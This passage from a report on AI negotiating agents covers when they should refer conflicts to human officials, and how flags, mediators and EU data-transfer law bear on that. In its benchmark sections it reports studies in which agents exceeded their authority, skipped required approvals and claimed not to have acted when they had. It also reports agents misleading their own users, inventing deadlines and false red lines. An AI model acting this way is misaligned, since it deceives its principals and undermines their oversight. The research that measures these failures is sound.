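Here *p* is the probability that the term contains a conflict, *L* is the loss if the agent decides wrongly, and *c* is the cost of having a person check. Suppose a lawyer's review costs €2,000 and a mistake would cost the agency €500,000 in fines and legal fees. The threshold is 2,000 ÷ 500,000, or 0.4%, so an agent that is 99% sure a clause is harmless should still ask. If a mistake would cost only €10,000, the threshold rises to 20%.

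*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for agents in general. An agent escalates if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over its budget. Any one of these is enough, so it escalates an irreversible action even when its confidence is high.

The formula assumes that the lawyer spots every conflict. If she spots only 80%, a review prevents less of the loss and the threshold rises to 0.5%.

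The agent's probabilities also have to be *calibrated*, which means that among clauses it rates at 1%, about one in a hundred contains a conflict. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for a model that can pass its task to a stronger model, and proves that the method's success depends on calibration. It leaves open whether current models' confidence signals are good enough. Checking calibration is difficult when the threshold is so low. If an agent rates 1,000 clauses at 0.4%, four of them should contain a conflict, but the number could easily range from one to eight by chance.

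### Losses without a price

For a reserved matter, the director has no sensible figure to enter for *L*. Suppose she values the exposure of the scans to B's security service at €500,000. An agent that estimates a 0.3% chance that a clause permits such access would accept the clause without telling her. If she enters €50 billion to express that no payment would justify the exposure, the threshold for referral falls to 0.000004% and almost every clause goes to her. Any figure in between still puts a price on the exposure, and the agency refuses to make that trade.

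The formula also treats a review as a way to get a more accurate answer. But in a value conflict, the director's answer counts because she has the authority to give it. An agent that could predict her decision perfectly would still have to ask, just as a clerk who knows how a judge will rule still can't issue the judgment.

The agent still has to recognise a reserved matter before it can refer it, and the institute's draft never names the security service. The director can deal with this uncertainty without setting a price, for example by having software refer every clause that mentions a public authority, a legal demand or disclosure to a third party. Most of these clauses will be harmless, but a forty-clause licence will contain only a few of them.

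### Too many flags

A ministry with thousands of contracts has to be selective about which deals it refers to people. Suppose its agents negotiate 10,000 deals a year, 200 of which contain a real conflict, and its detector is right 95% of the time, both for deals with a conflict and for deals without one.

| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
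| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Although the detector is rarely wrong, 72% of its flags are false because deals without a conflict are so much more common. The flagged deals are still worth reviewing: at €2,000 each, 680 reviews cost €1.36 million, compared with €20 million for reviewing every deal. An unflagged deal has about a 0.1% chance of containing a conflict, below the 0.4% threshold at which a review is worth its cost. The ten missed conflicts still cost €5 million in total.

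The reviewers may miss more conflicts than the detector does. People who see repeated false alarms start dismissing real ones too, which is known as *alert fatigue*. If tired reviewers dismiss a fifth of the 190 real conflicts the detector flags, they miss another 38, at a cost of €19 million. People also tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is known as *automation bias*, and those who trust a system more are less likely to notice when it fails. An official who has learned that unflagged deals are nearly always safe may stop reading them, in which case nobody will catch the ten conflicts the detector missed.

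Delay adds to the cost of referral. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study this in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a paper on *learning to defer*, in which software learns when to leave a decision to a person. Referred cases join a queue, so their rule refers a case only if the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus that of the added congestion. Suppose a delayed deal costs €100 a day and a new case would wait 80 days. The wait adds €8,000 to the €2,000 review, so the chance of error needed to justify referral rises from 0.4% to 2%.

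This is reasonable for losses measured in money, but it would be indefensible for the security service's access to the scans, because that access is just as serious when the lawyers are busy. The ministry should therefore assign separate reviewers to reserved matters and keep those matters out of the ordinary queue.

Saketos and colleagues also address a feedback problem. People check the model's judgment only in the cases the system refers to them, so if the model becomes overconfident about one type of case, the system stops receiving the evidence that would correct it. Their algorithm starts by treating the model as unreliable and refers more cases until the reviews show otherwise. The ministry could also have lawyers read a random sample of unflagged deals, but the sample would have to be large, because they would find on average about one missed conflict per 1,000 deals.

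In tests on mathematical and medical questions, the algorithm worked well when the experts were busy, but Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops this assumption. In its simulations, a person's accuracy first improves with practice and then declines with workload, and the software accounts for both effects when deciding what to refer.

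The ministry also has simpler remedies. If 300 of the 680 flags concern the same standard clause, one careful decision about the clause can settle most of those 300. The ministry could also mix a few invented conflicts into the flags and count how many its reviewers catch, which would show that they were tired before they missed a real conflict.

### How well agents judge when to ask

The invented detector finds 95% of conflicts. Language models did much worse in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a 2026 paper by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues that covers 300 programming and database tasks. The researchers removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task. One database question asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing facts.

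Given all the facts, four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the programming tasks, with three attempts at each. When the models had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the programming tasks.

*Recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had 61% recall and 54% precision, while GPT-5.4 had only 23% recall. A detector with 61% recall would miss 78 of the ministry's 200 conflicts, although a missing fact in a database task is quite different from a clash between two laws.

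Claude's recall fell to 11% when it could read the task description but not explore the database. Many gaps became visible only after work had begun, so the agency's agent should check for conflicts after every new draft, not just at the start. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. The model then solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks, so agents can learn some of this judgement.

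*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents stop when they should. The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and should refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single change. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

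The results for contradictory instructions are the most relevant to negotiation. On average, models acted correctly in 90% of the tasks without a contradiction but stopped in only 41% of those with one. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should have stopped, it took the action and then claimed that it hadn't.

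Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that from one generation to the next, models often got better at either completing tasks or stopping but worse at the other, so a better negotiator isn't necessarily better at knowing when to stop.

Explicitly instructing agents to ask doesn't solve the problem either. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as agents for consumers, for example in refund disputes. Each agent had a limit on the terms it could accept, and needed the consumer's approval for a range of offers and for some documents. Depending on the model, agents skipped a required approval in 2–23% of episodes. Across all models, in 48% of agreements the agent accepted terms beyond its limit, exceeded its authority or revealed a confidence. With one of the models, Liu added ordinary software that checked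 each binding step, which prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. The software that enforces the agency's mandate should therefore also enforce its escalation rules.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

Referral is only one way to involve people. The director could instead approve every offer, or write the offers herself and have the agent comment on them. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared such arrangements in an experiment from February 2026. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with each type of assistance, all of it based on the same AI model:

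- An **adviser** suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- A **coach** commented on the move that the player had planned.
- A **delegate** moved for the player, who couldn't veto the decision.

Players could also make any move without help. Afterwards, 44% preferred the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, and the rest wanted none of them. But only the delegate seemed to raise the groups' total gains. Earlier groups without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gain, and access to a delegate added about 8 percentage points. This result is weak because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

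The paper attributes the difference to a "human filter", meaning that players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals, which created more value than their own. The rules of the game may have contributed. Each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took about ten seconds to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice. The players had no commitments beyond the value of their chips, whereas someone in the hospital talks might reject a profitable proposal because it breaks a promise to patients.

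The experiment gives some support to letting the agency's agent negotiate the fee without the director, so that she can spend her time on matters that need her. The agent would still have to be able to consult her, and this can change how an agent behaves. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games. In some, the agent received its user's preferences in writing and worked alone. In others, it could consult a user, played by another model, who had to approve the final deal.

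Agents with a user obtained 13.7% higher payouts on average. The gain came from what the user told them, since it disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". But the agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games, mostly by misreporting what had happened in the talks. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents did this in 8.6% of games even when the user never gave an opinion.

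Another model judged which statements were misleading, and real officials may ask harder questions than a simulated user. But the simulated users couldn't see the messages between the agents, and a busy director might not read them either. She would then depend on her agent's account when making her decision.

### What the conflict flag contains

The flag should therefore give the director the evidence as well as the agent's account of it. By the time the agency's agent raises the matter of the security service, the two agents have provisionally agreed on a ten-year licence for the whole archive, with processing in A and a fee of €6 million. Its flag could look like this, with invented laws and costs:

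| Part of the flag | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Clause 14 of the draft: the institute will "comply with lawful requests from public authorities" | Both sides |
| Clashing constraints | (1) A forbids foreign access to the scans without a court order. (2) B compels anyone there who controls data to hand it over without a court order. (3) The institute controls the scans. | Both sides |
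| Sources | (1) Section 12 of A's patient data law. (2) Section 30 of B's security law. (3) Clause 3 of the draft. The flag links to each text and gives the date of the version used. | Both sides |
| Reason for referral | Reserved matter 5(a) in the agency's mandate | Both sides |
| Options checked | (a) The institute promises to challenge every demand in court. This fails, because B's law requires it to hand over the scans first. (b) The agency keeps control, runs the analysis in A and sends back measurements. This works if a court in B would agree that the institute no longer controls the scans. (c) B exempts the scans from its law. This works. (d) The parties drop the licence. | Both sides |
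| Cost to the agency | (b) €700,000 for staff and computing. (c) A delay of a year or more. (d) The €3 million it would gain from the licence. | Agency only |
| Who can decide | The director and the institute's head for (b), B's legislature for (c), and either party for (d). Nobody in the talks can waive A's law. | Both sides |
| Deadline | Day 60 of the 90-day mandate | Both sides |

The software that searches for the smallest conflicting set can fill in the constraints and check the options against the encoded rules, so the agent doesn't have to propose any options to the institute, which its mandate wouldn't allow. The software should copy the disputed wording directly from the draft, because the agent may misreport it.

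The flag includes no recommendation. The director could ask the agent for one after writing down her own first view, which would reduce the risk that she simply adopts the agent's.

Both sides need to see the same description of the conflict. If each agent wrote its own, the director might read that B wants to spy on patients while the institute's head reads that A distrusts foreign scientists, and they would start out discussing different problems. The agents should therefore agree on the shared entries before sending them, and record any disagreement next to the entry it concerns. For example, the institute might dispute constraint 3, arguing that its researchers only view the scans.

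The entries under "Cost to the agency" have to stay private. From the third, the institute could work out that the agency would accept €3 million instead of €6 million. In Liu's experiment, a simple rule-based agent obtained 70% of the available surplus on average, but none of it after he added one sentence that revealed the agent's limit. His simulated counterparty exploited every disclosure, which real ones often fail to do. But the language models revealed their limit in 2–80% of episodes, so the agency shouldn't rely on its agent to remove the private entries. Separate software should send those entries directly to the director.

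### What stops while people decide

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent which escalates should suspend its work until someone with the necessary authority responds. This is safe, but the hospital talks don't need to stop completely. The agents should freeze only clause 14 and any connected term, such as who controls the scans. Nobody should sign the licence or transfer any data in the meantime.

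The agents can keep discussing the fee and the retention period as long as everything they agree on remains provisional. Option (b) would add €700,000 to the agency's costs, so a fee fixed before the director decides might be too low. If the agents settle everything else first and only the security clause is holding up a €6 million contract, the director's colleagues may also press her to approve it.

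A freeze can favour one side if the other has an offer that is about to expire. The agents should therefore extend the deadlines of all open offers by the length of the freeze, while leaving both parties free to walk away.

If the director doesn't answer, her silence must not count as consent. She may be on leave, or the flag may be one of thirty that arrived that morning. If silence meant approval, a counterpart could also exploit that rule by raising difficult clauses just before a public holiday. Agents sometimes invent deadlines for objecting. In one of the games run by Pan and colleagues, an agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

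Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest a *veto window*, in which an agent goes ahead unless its user objects in time. This could suit a small change in the fee, where a mistake would do little harm. A veto window is wrong for a reserved matter, because the agency's mandate requires the director to settle each one in writing.

The flag also needs to specify what happens if nobody answers. It could go to the director's deputy on day 60, and the talks would end without a licence if there was still no decision ten days later. An official who dislikes the deal could then block it by ignoring the flag. The agency can discourage this by recording who received the flag and when, and by telling the institute that the talks ended for lack of a decision, so that the institute doesn't mistake silence for a refusal on principle.

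### Invented red lines

Because escalation takes an issue out of the bargaining, a party can gain by claiming a commitment it doesn't have. Suppose the institute's agent falsely claims that B's law forbids research bodies to pay more than €4 million for data. If the agency's agent believes this, it will think the fee for the ten-year licence must fall between €3 million and €4 million. Splitting the difference then gives €3.5 million instead of €6 million, which saves the institute €2.5 million.

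Liu included invented legal and policy caps among the tactics in his experiment. These caps made no measurable difference to how often agents represented their consumers faithfully. However, he counted any agreement within the consumer's limits as faithful if the agent had breached no duty, so an agent that believed in a cap and accepted a poor price could still be counted as faithful.

An agent may also invent a red line that its principal never wanted. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 2.9% of the games without a user and 17.4% of those with one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". The tactic barely affected payouts. In the hospital talks it could do harm, because the director might spend weeks on a conflict that the other agent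 made up.

False claims about the law are the easiest to catch, because the flag has to cite a provision that the agency's lawyer can look up. For other commitments, the agents can exchange lists of reserved matters before the first offer, when neither side knows yet which issues will give it an advantage. A party that adds a matter later would have to produce a document that predates the talks or explain what has changed. Some sincere commitments are undocumented, so a named official should be able to vouch for one in writing. Unlike an AI agent, the official would have a reputation to lose if the claim proved false.

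The parties could also agree that nobody gets a concession for withdrawing a red line. This would remove most of the benefit of inventing one, but it would give a party less reason to withdraw a red line that it adopted by honest mistake.

The institute's agent could also escalate conflicts to waste time, raising twenty trivial ones to tire the agency's reviewers or use up the 90 days of the agency's agent's mandate. It would be sensible to freeze an issue only when the flag is complete, with its constraints and sources. The agency should also track how many conflicts the institute raises and when. If they come mainly when the talks over money are going badly, the director has reason to ask the institute's head about them directly.

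### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a law on human oversight of AI, but it covers only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

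- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

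None of this applied yet in early December 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

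Even if A were an EU member, Article 14 would probably not cover the agency's agent. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the high-risk areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Licensing hospital scans for research doesn't obviously belong to any of them. An agent that negotiated with job applicants might well be high-risk, because it could affect who gets hired.

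Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement wouldn't take such an agent out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, Gowling WLG, reports that regulators would assess a system of several agents as a whole, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a risky task among them.

The agency could still use Article 14 as a checklist. The agency's power to revoke the mandate serves as a stop button, and the flag helps the director interpret what the agent has found. But the article doesn't specify when an agent must refer a decision or how many flags one reviewer can handle. Its requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" might fill part of that gap, since a court could find that a ministry lacks effective oversight if its reviewers approve hundreds of flags unread.

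## How people settle a conflict that agents have raised

The director can answer the flag on clause 14 by choosing one of the options it lists, or she and the institute's head can look for options the software didn't find.

### Ways to keep the deal

Under option (b), the agency would keep control of the scans, run the institute's analysis in A and send back measurements. Suppose the lawyers confirm this is legal in both jurisdictions, but the institute's head objects that the agency would see her unpublished work and could delay it. The two officials instead agree that an independent data centre in A will act as trustee, holding the scans and running the institute's programs on them. The institute never controls the scans, so B's law can't make it hand them over.

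The trustee costs the institute €1 million, so the ten-year licence is now worth €8 million to the institute instead of €9 million. It still costs the agency €3 million. The surplus falls from €6 million to €5 million, and an equal split sets the fee at €5.5 million and leaves each side €2.5 million better off. Option (b) would have added only €700,000 to the agency's costs and left a surplus of €5.3 million. The parties are in effect paying €300,000 between them to keep the agency out of the institute's research. The software couldn't have suggested this because nobody had told it that the institute cared about keeping the agency out.

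An exception frees one case from a rule that otherwise stays in place. Only the body that made the rule, or someone it has authorised, can grant one. If B's legislature exempted the scans, the parties wouldn't need a trustee and the surplus would return to 6. According to the flag, the exemption would take a year or more. Even if it were guaranteed, waiting would make sense only if the delay cost the two sides less than €1 million together. If the legislature is equally likely to agree or refuse, and the parties can still use the trustee after a refusal, the delay must cost less than €500,000.

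A could also recognise a safeguard in B as equivalent to its own. If B set up a panel of independent judges to approve its security service's demands, A's government might have the power to treat the panel's approval as the court order that A's law requires. Neither jurisdiction would have to adopt the other's legal system, but A would rely on B to keep the panel independent for ten years.

Finally, the parties can agree on the part of the deal that nobody disputes. The agency could sell the institute statistics that identify no patient and leave the scans for later. If the statistics cost €500,000 to prepare and are worth €2 million to the institute, the surplus is only €1.5 million, but the study can begin. The parties should not treat deleting clause 14 from the full licence as a partial agreement, because the institute would then control the scans, B's law would apply, and the security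 service would have access by default.

### When no deal is the right result

Suppose B's government insists that its security service be able to obtain any patient data that B's public institutes use for research, even if a trustee abroad holds it. That rules out the trustee, the exemption and the panel of judges. The agency could still sell the statistics, but it should refuse to license the scans.

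The earlier calculation of a surplus of 6 for ten years in A assumed that the security service would have no access. With access, the licence would break A's law and the agency's promise to patients, so no fee can bring it into the zone of possible agreement. A higher offer might even harden the agency's position, as it did among people with sacred values in the surveys on peace deals. The agency keeps its scans, and the institute can look for data elsewhere.

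The agency should count a justified refusal like this one as a success. If it judged its agents by how many talks ended in a deal, it would count this result as a failure and might adjust the agent to avoid it. It should also record which constraint ended the talks, so the director can reopen them if B changes its position.

### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The European Union and the United States have had a similar dispute for more than 25 years over the personal data that companies send from Europe to America. Human officials negotiated every arrangement and relied mainly on recognition, which the EU grants through adequacy decisions. The European Commission issues one when it finds another country's protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining data adequacy*.

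The first arrangement, Safe Harbor, dates from July 2000. American companies could choose to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Commission accepted that data sent to those companies was adequately protected. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, then asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator rejected his complaint, mainly because the Commission had already found the protection adequate.

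The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) declared Safe Harbor invalid in October 2015. The scheme's main weakness, according to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission’s US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015), was that its principles bound the companies that had signed up but not the American authorities, and a company had to disregard the principles whenever they conflicted with national security requirements. Clause 14 has a similar weakness. The Commission had examined only the scheme, when it should have examined American law as well.

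The court also held that national regulators must be free to investigate a complaint about a country that the Commission has approved. One user could therefore reopen a question that the Commission had treated as settled.

Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in July 2016 and let Europeans complain about surveillance to an ombudsperson. The CJEU struck it down four years later, again because of the reach of American surveillance and the lack of an effective remedy. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), the ombudsperson was no substitute for a court because the arrangement did not guarantee her independence or her power to give the intelligence services binding orders.

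The same judgment upheld the Commission's standard contract clauses, which don't bind foreign authorities either, because they set out what companies must do when foreign law conflicts with the clauses. The exporter and the recipient must check the destination's law before any transfer. If the recipient later finds that it can't comply with the clauses, it must tell the exporter, which must then suspend the transfer or end the contract.

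The agency could put the same duties in its licence, but they would do little good if the institute already had copies of the scans, since ending a contract doesn't retrieve a copy. The duties would work much better if a trustee ran the institute's programs, because the trustee could stop running them on the day the problem arose.

### The Data Privacy Framework

Before the third attempt, the United States changed its own rules. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance and created the Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. The Commission approved the new arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Participating companies certify to the US Department of Commerce each year that they follow the framework's principles, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review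 of EU-US Data Privacy Framework* reports that the Commission concluded the American authorities had put all the elements in place.

The framework was still in force on 19 November 2026, with more than 3,700 participating organisations (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). By then, a European court had dismissed a challenge from Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. He had argued that the review court depended on the American executive and that intelligence agencies collected data in bulk without prior authorisation (IDPC, *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework*, 2025).

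The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. It found that the review court had safeguards for its independence, including limits on the removal of its judges, according to SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*. It also noted that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can change or cancel its approval. Latombe's appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, is pending.

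The appeal may depend on the date as of which the judges assess the framework. The General Court assessed it as it stood when the Commission adopted it. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, points out that the court therefore did not consider later events in the United States. President Trump had removed several members of a privacy oversight board that helps to appoint the review court's judges, and the board could no longer function. Allioui adds that the Court of Justice has previously considered the situation at the time of the appeal.

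A further problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. A month later Anu Talus, who chairs the board of Europe's data protection regulators, pointed out in a letter to the European Commission that its approval of the framework explicitly mentions the commissioners' protection from dismissal. Talus asked the Commission to assess what losing that protection means for the framework (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*).

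*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Schrems's campaign group noyb, goes further and argues that the framework's whole structure has collapsed. It calls on the Commission to withdraw its approval. The approval remains legally in force until the Commission withdraws it or an EU court annuls it. Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not filed it by 19 November.

Duball reports that officials on both sides defended the framework at a conference that month. Alex Greenstein of the Department of Commerce said that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and that a complaint goes through several other stages before it reaches the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side rather than government access. Both replies are about the ruling's practical importance. Under EU law, it also matters whether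 a country has an independent regulator, and the Commission relied on the FTC's independence when it approved the framework. The ruling is therefore a serious legal problem even if companies and their customers have noticed no change.

### Why a workable text didn't end the dispute

The negotiators did settle which companies could take part, what those companies had to promise and where Europeans could complain. Companies sent data under Safe Harbor for fifteen years and under Privacy Shield for four, and the present framework has lasted more than three.

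The texts did not settle how far a state may search foreigners' data for its own security or who should make the final decision on that, and the negotiators lacked the power to settle either question. The Commission can't waive the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so any compromise it makes on them can be challenged in court. The White House could limit surveillance by executive order, but a later president can revoke the order. The White House also can't promise that FTC commissioners will be independent, because the Supreme Court has ruled that their protection from dismissal is unconstitutional.

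The third arrangement also depended on facts that changed after its adoption. If A recognises B's panel of judges, the licence should therefore name the features that justified the recognition, such as the judges' protection from dismissal, and suspend the institute's access if any of those features is lost. The director should expect a challenge from someone who took no part in the talks. A patient in A could persuade a court to strike down the director's compromise, as Schrems did with the Commission's.

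An unstable settlement can still be worth having. Each arrangement let companies transfer data for years, and each replacement gave Europeans more protection on paper than the one before. But a court that strikes down an arrangement can't undo surveillance that has already happened. This gives the agency a strong reason to prefer the trustee, which keeps the scans in A, over recognition, which would leave them exposed if B's safeguards failed.

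### AI mediators

AI can help the officials look for a settlement as well as report the conflict to them. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works like this:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
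2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predictions to select the ones with the broadest support.
4. The members criticise the leading statement, and the system drafts new versions that take their criticisms into account.

The research involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also often moved closer together. The preference was modest, however, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Participants were also giving personal opinions, whereas the director has to answer for a contract. The experiment therefore suggests that AI can draft a fair summary of what the agency and the institute have in common, but not that it can resolve their disagreements.

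*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested AI mediation in an angrier setting. Each of the 164 participants played an online seller quarrelling with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. Both sides had posted negative reviews of each other, and they could bargain over the refund, the reviews and apologies.

Some sellers had no mediator, some had an untrained person recruited online, and some had an AI. After each message, a small model rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. Both the human and AI mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

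The AI mediator did not clearly prevent breakdowns. One side walked away in 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one, and chance could easily explain these differences. But the AI seemed to calm the sellers. A language model scored the negative emotion in their messages from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.24 before the AI intervened to 0.18 afterwards. It did not fall significantly in the other two groups. The model's scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger but not at all for fear.

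The AI mediators also suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different issues, joint gains seemed larger in the disputes that the AI mediated, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The comparison doesn't show how the AI would compare with a trained mediator, or how well it would mediate between two angry people.

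Proposing trade-offs is useful in a quarrel over a jersey, but it suits clause 14 poorly. An official who believes that patients' trust should not be traded away may be offended if a mediator asks what she would accept in exchange for it. The parties should therefore tell an AI mediator which matters are reserved. On those, it could ask about reasons and safeguards, but it should never propose a trade.

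### Neutrality and smooth wording

A mediator can treat both sides equally and still be biased towards a deal. In the experiment by Hale and Gratch, human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, and the AI had instructions to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement". If B insisted on access to the scans, such a mediator would push the director towards a licence she ought to refuse. The mediator's instructions should therefore list "no deal" as an acceptable result.

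Treating the sides equally is also difficult. Hale and Gratch warn that language models may take an overly Western perspective, which could worsen outcomes in disputes between cultures. The agency and the institute could test a mediator for this bias by swapping the parties in the case file, as in the test for biased conflict detection. They should also keep their reservation values out of the file, since the mediator's fee proposals could reveal them.

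A more serious objection is that a mediator can propose wording that both sides accept because they understand it differently. A system that searches for the statement with the broadest support may favour vague statements, since people find little in them to reject. Suppose the mediator proposes that the institute "will protect the scans to the highest standard the law allows". The director thinks this bans access by the security service, but the institute's head thinks it permits access, because B's law allows no protection against that service.

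To check whether vague wording has only hidden the conflict, the officials can each say separately what the institute will do if the security service demands the scans on Monday morning. If their answers differ, the conflict remains. Diplomats sometimes use vague wording so that cooperation can begin before they have resolved everything. That is reasonable when the disputed event is unlikely or its effects can be undone, but the agency can't undo the disclosure of a scan.

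A calmer conversation can also hide a disagreement. According to mediation research cited by Hale and Gratch, emotion helps reveal the values under threat. If a mediator rewrites the director's angry refusal as a polite concern, the institute's head may mistake it for an opening bid. The mediator should therefore pass on the director's original words along with any summary.

Translation can create the opposite problem, an apparent disagreement where none exists. Allioui suggested that the General Court had weakened the test for adequate protection by requiring "substantial" instead of "essential" equivalence. A reader commented on her article that the English version of the ruling says "essential" throughout, and that the French versions of both Schrems judgments had already used "substantiellement". If A and B use different languages, their officials should compare both versions of a disputed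 term before arguing about it.

### Returning the decision to the agents

Once the officials have chosen the trustee, the agents need more than a note telling them so. The director signs a revised mandate and marks the old one as revoked in the agency's register. The new version makes these changes:

1. **Settled wording.** Clause 14 names the trustee, gives it sole control of the scans and bars the institute from obtaining copies. The agent may not alter this clause.
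2. **Fee.** Aim for €5.5 million, with the institute paying the trustee. Accept no less than €3 million.
3. **Scope.** The settlement applies only to this licence and this trustee.
4. **Conditions.** Return to the director if B changes its law on who controls data, or if a company from B offers to buy the trustee.
5. **Reserved matters.** Access by security services remains reserved. Refer any other wording on the subject to the director.

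The institute's head revises her agent's mandate too. Before the talks resume, software compares the wording of clause 14 in the two mandates, while each side's fee limits stay hidden. The agents then have to reopen the fee, because their provisional figure of €6 million didn't allow for the trustee's cost.

### When one compromise becomes a rule

Suppose the agency's agent keeps a memory of past decisions and records that a trustee solves the problem of security access. A year later, another institute asks for genetic data. The agent proposes a trustee and treats the matter as settled. But results from genetic data may identify a patient even when the data never leave the trustee's servers, and the director has never considered that risk.

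Software that infers preferences from past deals could make a worse mistake. Because the fee fell from €6 million to €5.5 million when the parties added the trustee, the software might infer that the agency values its patients' confidentiality at €500,000, and then accept access by a security service in return for €600,000. The record of the decision should state that the director refused access at any price, and that the €500,000 reduction was only the agency's share of the cost of a safeguard.

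Referring every similar case to the director would avoid these errors, but she would soon have too many flags to read carefully. A general rule is reasonable if it has clear limits. Rijo describes several such limits in the EU's adequacy decisions. Each decision defines the territory and sectors it covers. Canada's, for example, applies only to commercial organisations subject to its private-sector privacy law. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years, and can suspend or repeal it if data protection declines.

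The director could write her own rule in the same way. After several similar licences, she might let the agent accept the trustee clause without asking her, but only if the data are hospital scans, the institute is in B and the trustee is on an approved list. The rule would expire after two years, or earlier if B changed its law on who controls data. A request for genetic data would still go to her.

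## When an agreement binds, and who answers for harm

Under their revised mandates, the two agents settle on a fee of €5.5 million and sign the ten-year licence. No person has read the final text. Whether the licence binds the agency and the institute depends mainly on contract law, most of which predates software that can negotiate. International law also matters if an agent's conduct leads A to break a promise to B.

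### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

The most direct attempt to write rules for such contracts is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and later published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a draft for legislatures to copy, and it has no force until one enacts it. This one covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, including systems such as language models, which can respond differently to the same input.

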